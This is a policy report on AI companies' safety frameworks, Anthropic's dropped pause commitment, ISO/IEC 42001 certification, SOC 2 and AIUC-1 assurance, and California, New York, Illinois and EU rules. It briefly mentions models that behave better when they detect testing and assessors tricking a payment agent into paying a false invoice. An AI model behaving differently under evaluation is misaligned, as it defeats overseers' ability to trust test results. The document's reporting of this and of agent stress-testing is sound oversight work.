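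Neither company published a clear justification for its changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public document, or might have learned that an earlier commitment was badly designed. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell these cases from a company weakening its commitments.

### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

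Anthropic did explain its changes, and they went further. It had described its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

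| Subject | Before (version 2.2) | After (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards, with an exception if competitors lacked them | Delays if Anthropic has a clear lead, or until it matches rivals that all have strong safety measures |
| Protecting weights from state hackers | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the industry |
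| Written case that AI researchers are safe | Required once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A recommendation to the industry, at a higher threshold |
| Public assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones |
| Outside review of that assessment | No such report to review | Required if a model is highly capable and the public version leaves out important information |
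| Safety goals | No roadmap | A published roadmap that isn't binding, with Anthropic grading its own progress |

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so it could not use them to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. And some of the safeguards it would have needed for more capable models were impossible for any one company to put in place alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

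All three rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer stops while the rest carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its chance to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

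Williams and Freund found that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy already had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was binding. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

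Well before Anthropic removed its pause commitment, the commitment was weaker evidence than it looked, and Williams and Freund already thought the company was unlikely to pause. Taking the commitment at face value was a mistake similar to seeing an ISO logo and missing the scope statement.

Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, but they later viewed it more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they know of no other frontier developer that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces, if the cost is similar. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges whether it has met them and decides what to redact. In April 2026, a trust outside its board of directors gained the power to request an outside review of the risk reports and to approve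 or reject the reviewer.

Anthropic has kept the new commitments at least in part. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished one goal, an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months before the target date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

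The text doesn't fully explain what Anthropic has done since then. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making its models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

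Anthropic held back even though it had dropped its commitment to pause, so in this case the weaker text did not mean weaker conduct. But no published rule required Anthropic to wait six weeks rather than two, and outsiders learned of the delay from the company itself.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) concludes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four cited what competitors might do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

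The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. The institute gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F in each area, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall | Overall, winter 2025 |
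|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | Not graded |

Of the eight companies graded twice, four received a lower overall grade the second time and one received a higher one. These changes are weak evidence about the companies' frameworks, because the overall grade also covers matters such as military use and harm to users, and the institute added two indicators in those areas. Anthropic's overall grade didn't change in the six months when it dropped its pause commitment.

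The panel isn't neutral about AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several panel members, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share its worries. Another member, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own controls.

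These views could well have lowered the grades. They matter less to the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check against the documents. Anthropic's own explanation and the GovAI analysis confirm the finding for Anthropic, and Stelling and colleagues independently found Google DeepMind's new provision about competitors.

Their study also helps show what the other companies had committed to. OpenAI promised to stop development if a model reached its highest threshold without adequate safeguards. But OpenAI's leaders could decide without the company's safety advisory group, and another clause let the company take competitors' practices into account. An earlier OpenAI framework had set up a team to look for new kinds of risk, but the later version left out the team. Meta promised to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk, but only where its model would "uniquely enable"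 an attack. SaferAI scored no company above 50% on its commitment to stop.

The companies also expanded their frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation of people, models that pursue goals of their own and models used only internally. Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons when METR listed its contents in December 2025, but according to the July index it has provisions on losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute describes the updated frameworks as fuller, but found that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. The AI frameworks have grown in scope while losing several of their firmest commitments, whereas the forestry standards gained firm requirements.

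### Did late entrants weaken the frameworks?

SaferAI's scores give some support to the premise that growth brings in weaker applicants. The first three companies to publish average 29%, and the nine that came later average about 16%:

| When they published | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Within months of the first framework | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% | 29% |
| Later | G42 24%, Meta 21%, Microsoft 18%, Amazon 18%, xAI 16%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10%, Cohere 8% | 16% |

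Knowing only that a developer has a framework is therefore less informative than it was in early 2024. But some of the later companies build less capable models and may have less to write about. The scores also come from the versions in force in 2025, so they don't show how good each framework was when it first appeared.

Late entrants can't account for the weakened commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first to publish frameworks, and all three weakened their own. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment after the number of published frameworks had stopped growing. It cited what competitors might do, not the newcomers' thin documents, and that concern would apply equally if those competitors had no frameworks.

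Inattentive readers are also an unlikely cause. Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words about roughly 100 pages of frameworks, which is far more scrutiny than most ISO 9001 certificates get. The readers noticed the changes but had no easy way to reject a weaker framework, unlike a browser, which can reject a certificate.

Amodei argues that adoption strengthens safety practices in a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he claims, those companies take much more interest in the practice. Anthropic also says that some competitors copied its filters against biological weapons. These are claims by an interested party, though the spread of frameworks from one company to twelve is consistent with them.

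SaferAI's figures suggest that good practices spread between companies only to a limited extent. If they spread readily, the best company should score close to the 51% it could get by copying its peers, but it scores 34%. SaferAI plans to keep its method fixed, so a later round of scoring could show whether the gap is closing.

### Commitments tied to what competitors do

A framework that measures risk relative to competitors can become weaker without anyone editing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one unprotected model creates a 2% yearly chance that someone uses it to cause a disaster. A second raises the chance only to 2.1%, because most people who would misuse it could already use the first, and a third raises it to 2.2%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds just 0.1 percentage points to the risk from the other two, but if all three leave their models unprotected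 for that reason, the public faces a 2.2% yearly chance of disaster.

OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons partly avoids this because it measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021. That baseline doesn't change when a competitor releases something dangerous. But OpenAI's clause about competitors can still lower the safeguards that the threshold triggers.

Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues for flexibility on the grounds that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, both forum members, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify.

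Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to less at first, and to more if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that its risks are contained. Under this provision, wider adoption of good frameworks would make Anthropic's own commitment stricter, the opposite of what sceptics of adoption predict.

The difficulty is that the commitment depends on every competitor meeting the condition. If each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them will is 64% with two competitors but only 33% with five. The commitment therefore gets weaker as more companies learn to build highly capable models, and stronger as more of those companies adopt good safeguards. A count of published frameworks doesn't separate these two effects.

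### Thresholds that used to be far away

A promise to pause costs a company little while its models are far from the capability threshold that would trigger the pause. If a pause would cost $10 billion and there is a 1% chance of needing one in the coming year, the expected cost is $100 million. At a 50% chance, it is $5 billion. Companies may therefore weaken their commitments because their models have become more capable, regardless of how many other companies have adopted a framework.

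The timing of several revisions fits this explanation. Anthropic first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed the security part of the standard to no longer require protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it reported that it could barely rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and two weeks later version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds. Grok 4 then exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August 2025, left them out.

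Timing alone doesn't prove motive, and there is evidence on the other side. When Anthropic could not be sure whether its models had passed the threshold for biological weapons, it introduced most of the promised safeguards anyway. It had also loosened rules when no threshold was near. In 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse.

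A commitment can also be so burdensome that it makes the evidence less reliable. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to take expensive measures or even pause if it declared that a model had reached a high threshold. Williams and Freund note that this gave the company a reason not to declare it. With the pause requirement gone, Anthropic has less to lose by answering honestly.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic made such a declaration in November 2026, when it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said that its newest released model had probably not reached the threshold by itself. The declaration fits the idea that companies report more frankly when the penalty is lighter, but Anthropic may simply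 have reached the threshold. It was not especially quick to say so, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Developers may also learn less from tests as models improve, because a model that detects signs of testing may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

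### Fear of liability

Stelling and colleagues mention that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal claims, and California can now fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks. A lawyer would probably prefer "may notify" to "will notify", so xAI may have revised its wording because it was worried about liability. But xAI didn't give its reasons, and it may just have wanted more freedom.

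This explanation fits Anthropic's rewrite less well. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document to meet its legal duties, and two months later it removed the pause commitment from its voluntary policy. It could have kept the stricter promises in the voluntary policy and put the minimum in the legal document, although a court might still have considered both.

Of the four rival explanations, competition and the approach of the thresholds have the most support, and they probably work together. Anthropic's argument about competitors had less force when its most expensive commitments were years away. Researchers could separate the two explanations by watching companies with less capable models. If those companies weaken their commitments only when their own models get close to a threshold, the approach of the threshold is the better explanation. If they do so soon after the leaders,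 they are more likely to be following the leaders' example. Williams and Freund worry about this second outcome because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could cite its change as an excuse.

### Where the comparison with certificates fails

With only twelve frameworks, one company's decision can change the overall findings, and a researcher can't repeat the kind of study Levine and Toffel did with nearly 1,000 Californian firms. The companies also influence each other directly. If Anthropic lowers a commitment, it changes the example that the others copy, whereas a brake maker that neglects its ISO 9001 procedures doesn't change the text its competitors must meet.

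The companies also have no common text. Two accredited ISO 9001 certificates to the same edition refer to the same requirements, so a buyer at least knows what both suppliers claim to have done. SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework at 34% and Cohere's at 8%, and Cohere's deals mostly with different harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination. A reader has to compare the documents themselves, and do so again after each revision. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026, and the company lists version 3.4 as current.

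Most importantly, a developer only has to publish its framework, and nobody has to approve it. A pass from a certifier has value because the certifier can fail the brake maker, however rarely it does so. Anthropic hires an outsider about once a year to check whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy, but the review doesn't assess whether those procedures made its models safer. A company that wants an outside body to judge it against a shared standard can apply for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how it governs its AI work.

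## Certificates for AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the approach of ISO 9001 to AI. A company sets up a system for governing its AI work, and a certifier audits that system. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard only in December 2023, so researchers have had little time to repeat the comparisons of early and late adopters that they made for ISO 9001.

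### What a company has to do

Suppose the payroll software firm that needed a SOC 2 report now adds an AI tool that ranks job applicants. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, explain how a company like this would prepare for certification. Both work for Schellman, a certifier. The main steps are:

1. The firm decides which products and processes its system will cover, and whether it is a producer, provider or user of AI.
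2. It assesses how the tool could affect people and the business. For example, the tool might rank good applicants too low because their careers were unusual.
3. It enters the risks in a register, judges how serious each one is and decides what to do about it.
4. It chooses controls from a list in the standard, such as testing each new version before release, and justifies its choices in a document called the statement of applicability.
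5. It keeps monitoring the risks once the system is running.

The firm also needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities and commitment from its senior managers, according to ISO's outline of the standard, *Information technology*.

The audit has the same two stages as an ISO 9001 audit. Auditors must also judge whether the firm has identified the controls its risks require, and whether it has met the objectives it set for the system. These duties appear in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist India's accreditation board uses to examine certifiers.

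### Conforming without showing that a model is safe

The firm sets those objectives itself, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate. Suppose the firm wants its tool to rank no more than 20% of the strongest applicants in the bottom half, and its tests show 15%. It has met its objective and can pass if the rest of its system is in order. A competitor that aims for 5% and measures 6% has a better tool, but has to explain to the auditor why it missed its objective.

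Auditors don't have to test the tool either. NABCB's checklist requires them to gather evidence through interviews, observation and a review of records. They could audit a frontier AI developer this way without finding out whether its model was dangerous. They could check whether the company had assessed the risk of the model helping someone make a weapon, and whether it had followed its procedure for dealing with that risk.

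According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a new company may be able to get certified before it is fully operational if it can show suitable policies, procedures and governance. The consortium also notes that no widely adopted standard fully deals with keeping a model's performance consistent when a company retrains it. A certificate can therefore stay valid while the company replaces or retrains the models it used at the time of the audit.

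Canada's accreditation body, the Standards Council of Canada, noticed the same limitation in a pilot. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, reports that the pilot assessed management systems against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and separately reviewed AI products. The council concluded that the standard is general by design, and it recommends adding a sector-specific scheme with criteria that auditors can test where the risks are higher.

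### How far the standard has spread

There is no reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The version of ISO's 2024 survey that Global STD published lists 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, though it includes an oil and gas industry standard with only 26 certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 was only a year old, so its absence doesn't mean that few companies were certified. Even a full count from CertSearch would leave out certificates from unaccredited certifiers.

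Some of the largest AI companies were among the first to get certified. According to AI CERTs, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft announced certificates within four months of each other, in a run of announcements that began in late 2024. AI CERTs also lists Anthropic. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025 and calls it the first, which seems to conflict with the 2024 announcements. It adds that IBM (for its Granite models), the software company UiPath and Singapore's Changi Airport followed.

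Anthropic got its certificate about a year before it dropped its commitment to pause. The standard lets a company change its own policies, so dropping the commitment would not by itself have put the certificate at risk. The certificate therefore did not assure buyers that Anthropic would keep its safety promises.

The number of certifiers is easier to track. The American accreditation body, ANAB, opened its programme in January 2024, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* records that 15 certifiers had applied before ANAB finished its first assessments. ANAB accredited Schellman first. DEKRA (2025) announced its ANAB accreditation in November 2025, and DQS followed in February 2026. By March, BSI (2026) had accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies. LRQA also has British accreditation. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*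 (2026) reports that an accounting firm joined them in July.

### Late rules for certifiers

ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, its rules for certifiers of AI management systems, in July 2025, about a year and a half after the standard they certify against. Certifiers already had to follow the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, but they had to decide for themselves what an AI auditor should know. ISO (2025) explains that auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises particular problems of ethics, data quality and transparency.

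Under the new rules, which ISO (2025) sets out in detail, each auditor must have:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that includes AI management-system audits;
- recent experience of at least ten days of auditing or three full management-system audits.

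The audit team as a whole must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people to the part of the management system that failed. Someone with one year of AI experience can probably tell whether a company tested its model, but may not be able to judge whether the test was good. The team can bring in a technical expert to help.

Lead auditors need experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had that in 2025, so until the end of 2027 candidates may instead count audits to ISO 27001, the information security standard. Some lead auditors may therefore be new to auditing AI management while many companies are getting their first certificate.

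To prevent conflicts of interest, a certifier may not advise an ISO/IEC 42001 client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out the client's internal audits or outsource the certification audit. It must have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to the client's turnover.

AI companies often want to keep their code and training data secret. Before the audit, the company must tell the certifier what it will not show. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the company properly without that material. If it can't, the audit may not go ahead until the company gives access. A company can therefore get certified without showing auditors its source code, if the certifier decides they don't need it.

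Accreditation bodies dealt with the missing rules in different ways. Canada accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, against a draft and then started moving it to the final text. ANAB had opened its programme 18 months before the rules came out, and its *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists them among its requirements. The British accreditation body, UKAS, took longer. It had six applicants for a pilot in July 2024, according to BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024). UKAS assessed BSI during and after the pilot before granting it the first British accreditation. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported the accreditation in January 2026.

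Sartoretto explains what the change meant for the Canadian certifier but not for companies it had already certified. There is no sign that accreditation bodies withdrew early certificates or ordered new audits. If Anthropic's January 2025 certificate follows the usual three-year cycle, it can remain valid until January 2028 even though the first audit predates the rules. Later surveillance audits should follow the new rules, but they examine only part of the system.

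### How long an audit takes

ISO/IEC 42006 bases audit time on the number of people whose work affects the AI management system, not on the company's whole staff. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives the starting figures for a first audit, in auditor-days:

| People in scope | AI producer | Developer or provider | AI user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
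| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Suppose the payroll software firm has 300 staff, and 40 of them build, test, supervise or support its AI. Because the firm both produces AI and uses other companies' AI tools, it counts as having several roles, and its first audit should take 11.5 days. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts each yearly surveillance audit at a third of that, or just under four days. The first audit and two surveillance audits together take about 19 days.

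For 86 to 125 people, the table gives 8 to 16 audit days, compared with 7 for ISO 9001. Certifiers may cut the ISO 9001 figure, but NABCB's checklist doesn't allow them to reduce the calculated total for an AI audit. This makes it harder for them to compete by offering shorter audits.

They could still compete over what goes into the calculation. If the payroll firm counted only the ten engineers who work most closely on the ranking tool, its audit would take 6.5 days instead of 11.5, a cut of more than 40%. The AIQI Consortium confirms that a company can certify a single department. But the certifier must ensure that the scope includes every significant process and risk relevant to the AI system, and Sensiba warns against leaving out support teams such as IT and legal staff. How well this works depends on how carefully certifiers question the headcount clients give them.

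The starting figures also don't depend on how powerful a company's models are. A company with 40 people working on a simple chatbot would start from the same number of days as one with 40 people in the same roles training frontier models, although the certifier can take the complexity of the work into account.

### Reading one certificate

In April 2026 the certifier LL-C issued certificate number 450027 to Auditdata, a Danish company that makes software and equipment for hearing clinics. The single page from LL-C (2026) contains these details:

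| Entry | What a buyer can infer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | LL-C audited how the company governs its AI work | Whether any AI system is accurate or safe |
| Scope: using AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, in consulting and in internal processes | The system covers AI that supports the company's own work | Which AI systems it covers, and whether any of them is part of a product |
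| Statement of applicability: version 02, 12 March 2026 | The company had a dated list of its chosen controls | Which controls it chose and which it left out |
| Last audit date on site: 2 April 2026 | At least part of the audit took place on site | How many days it took and what the auditors found |
| Decision: 9 April 2026 | LL-C decided a week after the last day on site | Whether the company still had minor faults to correct |
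| Valid until 8 April 2029, with the first surveillance audit due by 9 April 2027 | Auditors should return within a year | What changes before they do |
| No authority to label products, processes or services | The certificate is not a mark of approval for a product | |

The certificate's scope matters most. It describes Auditdata using AI to support its work and names no AI system. A clinic about to buy a hearing test might see the certificate and assume that LL-C had checked the test's AI, which the scope doesn't establish. Manimbo and Sigman tell companies to expect a very explicit scope that names the AI systems it covers. The statement of applicability may contain more detail, but the clinic would have to ask Auditdata for it.

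LL-C also writes that it monitors the company while the certificate is valid, but the only check with a date on the certificate is the surveillance audit due within a year. A reader might mistake the monitoring for continuous supervision.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to include the version of the statement of applicability and the notice about labelling, and LL-C included both. This is consistent with LL-C following the new rules but doesn't prove that it is accredited. The certificate's wording doesn't name an accreditation body, so a careful buyer would check for accreditation. LL-C provides a code for checking the certificate's validity on its website.

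A buyer who has done all this has reasonable evidence that Auditdata assigned responsibility for its use of AI, considered the risks and wrote down what it would do about them. To find out whether an AI product works, the buyer needs test results for that product.

### SOC 2 reports on AI companies

Many buyers already ask AI companies for a SOC 2 report. The report can give useful evidence about security, such as whether only approved staff could open the files containing a model's weights. It doesn't normally show whether the model gives false or harmful answers.

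Before the autumn of 2026, accountants had no common SOC 2 criteria for AI, so a company could include controls on its training data or leave them out. The draft criteria that Umesh describes would add optional prompts about AI risks. The AICPA's working group wants the new criteria to make reports more relevant and easier to use, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The separate proposal that O'Bannon reported on how companies describe their systems could also help buyers if it requires companies to explain where they use AI.

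The AICPA is also working on a more direct check of AI, a certification it announced in October 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC is a start-up that insures AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The certification combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

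Manimbo and Sigman explain that AIUC-1 requires technical tests as well as good governance. If the payroll firm used an agent to pay invoices, for example, an assessor might try to trick the agent into paying a false one. This would produce outcome evidence, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require an auditor to produce. The evidence would be useful only if the test was hard enough, and the firm would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the agent significantly.

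AIUC has mixed incentives. If it insures agents that pass its tests, it loses money when a bad one passes, which is a reason to keep the tests strict. But it also gains when more companies use its standard. The combined certification is too new to show which incentive is stronger.

The market for assessments is already growing. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced in November that it had become an accredited AIUC-1 assessor. Firms that sell several of these checks can save clients time by interviewing their staff once for all the checks, as Manimbo and Sigman recommend. The firms could also offer cheap packages, as Delve did with SOC 2 and ISO 27001. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a certifier to combine an AI audit with others only if the quality doesn't suffer.

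### What the certificate counts for under the EU AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that a company complies with the EU AI Act. The Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as tools for selecting job applicants, to have a quality management system. It also sets requirements for each high-risk system, including its accuracy, data and human oversight. The AIQI Consortium points out that ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with an organisation's practices, while the Act covers the safety of individual systems throughout their lives. NABCB's checklist also includes a note that a management-system audit is not an audit of legal compliance.

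If the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. In 2026 European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, *Information technology*, 2023) as a European standard. This added "EN" to its name but did not by itself create that presumption, and a buyer could easily think it did.

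In October 2025, Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, released for public comment a different draft standard, prEN 18286, for the Act's quality management requirement. It ties a company's procedures to the Act's requirements for its products, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company choose many of its own objectives. The payroll firm could reuse much of its paperwork, including its risk register, but would still have to show that the ranking tool itself complied with the law.

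### Which of the four premises has evidence

| Premise | Evidence from AI certificates so far | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Growth brings in weaker applicants | No comparison of early and late adopters | A forecast from older standards |
| Relying parties stop reading | No study of what buyers do with the certificates | A forecast from older standards |
| Certifiers compete on price and speed | More certifiers, and a warning about cheap unaccredited offers | Some evidence of competition, but none that audits have got worse |
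| Owners soften the text | Only one edition of the standard, and stricter rules for certifiers | No support so far |

Manimbo and Sigman have seen organisations from frontier AI developers to law firms and advertising agencies adopt ISO/IEC 42001. A wider mix of applicants doesn't necessarily mean weaker applicants, because a law firm that uses AI to search documents has much less to govern than a company that trains models. A fair test would therefore compare early and late adopters with the same role, perhaps by counting serious incidents.

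Buyers may already be misreading the certificates. José Costa of MHM Advisory told Sartoretto that his clients ask where their data is and how they can know that models "are trained responsibly". An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing such matters, but not where the data is. If buyers accept it as a full answer, they are making the same mistake that some made with SAS 70 reports. That wouldn't show, however, that buyers become less careful as the certificate spreads.

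The third premise has the most support, though not much. Costa also warned of cheap offers from certifiers without accreditation, whose competence nobody has checked. His own firm is accredited and competes with them, and he gave no prices or examples of bad audits. Accredited certifiers also have more competitors now, but nobody has published repeat inspections to show whether the added competition leads these certifiers to find fewer faults.

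ISO has not yet revised ISO/IEC 42001, so it has had no chance to soften the text to attract more companies. It tightened the rules for certifiers while the standard was spreading, although the temporary exception for lead auditors was made because experienced people were scarce. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so a review is due by the end of 2028. If that leads to a new edition, researchers could compare the two texts, as Judge-Lord and colleagues did for forestry, to see whether ISO dropped requirements that companies found expensive.

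## Laws and outside audits that build on companies' frameworks

AI developers can still choose whether to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the largest ones must publish a frontier safety framework. California and the European Union already require one, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027. Once every large developer has to publish a framework, readers learn nothing about a developer from the fact that it has published one, so a framework's value depends on what the law requires companies to put in it and on who checks.

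### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

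When the company releases a new model, SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, but not to prove that the model is safe. The company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The law requires no audit, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

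New York's RAISE Act now follows the same basic template as California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A 2025 bill text published by the New York State Senate would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, which SB 53 does not require. Campaigners also wanted compulsory audits, but neither state's law kept them, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains.

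Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. A large developer will have to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Skadden, 2026). The audits start in 2028. The law also covers auditors' access and the publication of their results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

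The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show compliance by following the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (2025). A developer that signs the chapter must define measurable risk tiers and release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, but publishes only summaries, and only when they help assess or reduce the risk. It must also bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

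| Rules | What the developer must prove | Who checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nothing before release | The Attorney General, by suing | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing before release | The Attorney General, by suing | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Its compliance, to an auditor, from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires, and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
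| EU Code of Practice | That risks are acceptable, by criteria it sets itself | The AI Office, and often outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports the New York fine, and Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments, reports the Illinois fines.

### Why a vaguer framework is safer for the company

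California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so each firm promise becomes something the company can be fined for. If a company breaks a promise *n* times, the Attorney General has a chance *q* of proving each breach and the fine is *F*, then

expected fines = n × q × F

Suppose a developer promises that outsiders will test every new model for four weeks before release, then skips the tests for two models because a rival is about to launch. If there is a 50% chance that the violations are proved and the developer is fined the maximum, its expected fine is $1 million. A developer that had written "we may involve outside testers where appropriate" could skip the same tests without being fined.

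California's SB 53 gives developers some incentive to write vaguely, but only a small one. The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers. If each early release earned an extra $20 million, a developer that broke its promise twice would gain $40 million, so the fine would do little to deter it and would give it little reason to write vaguely. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

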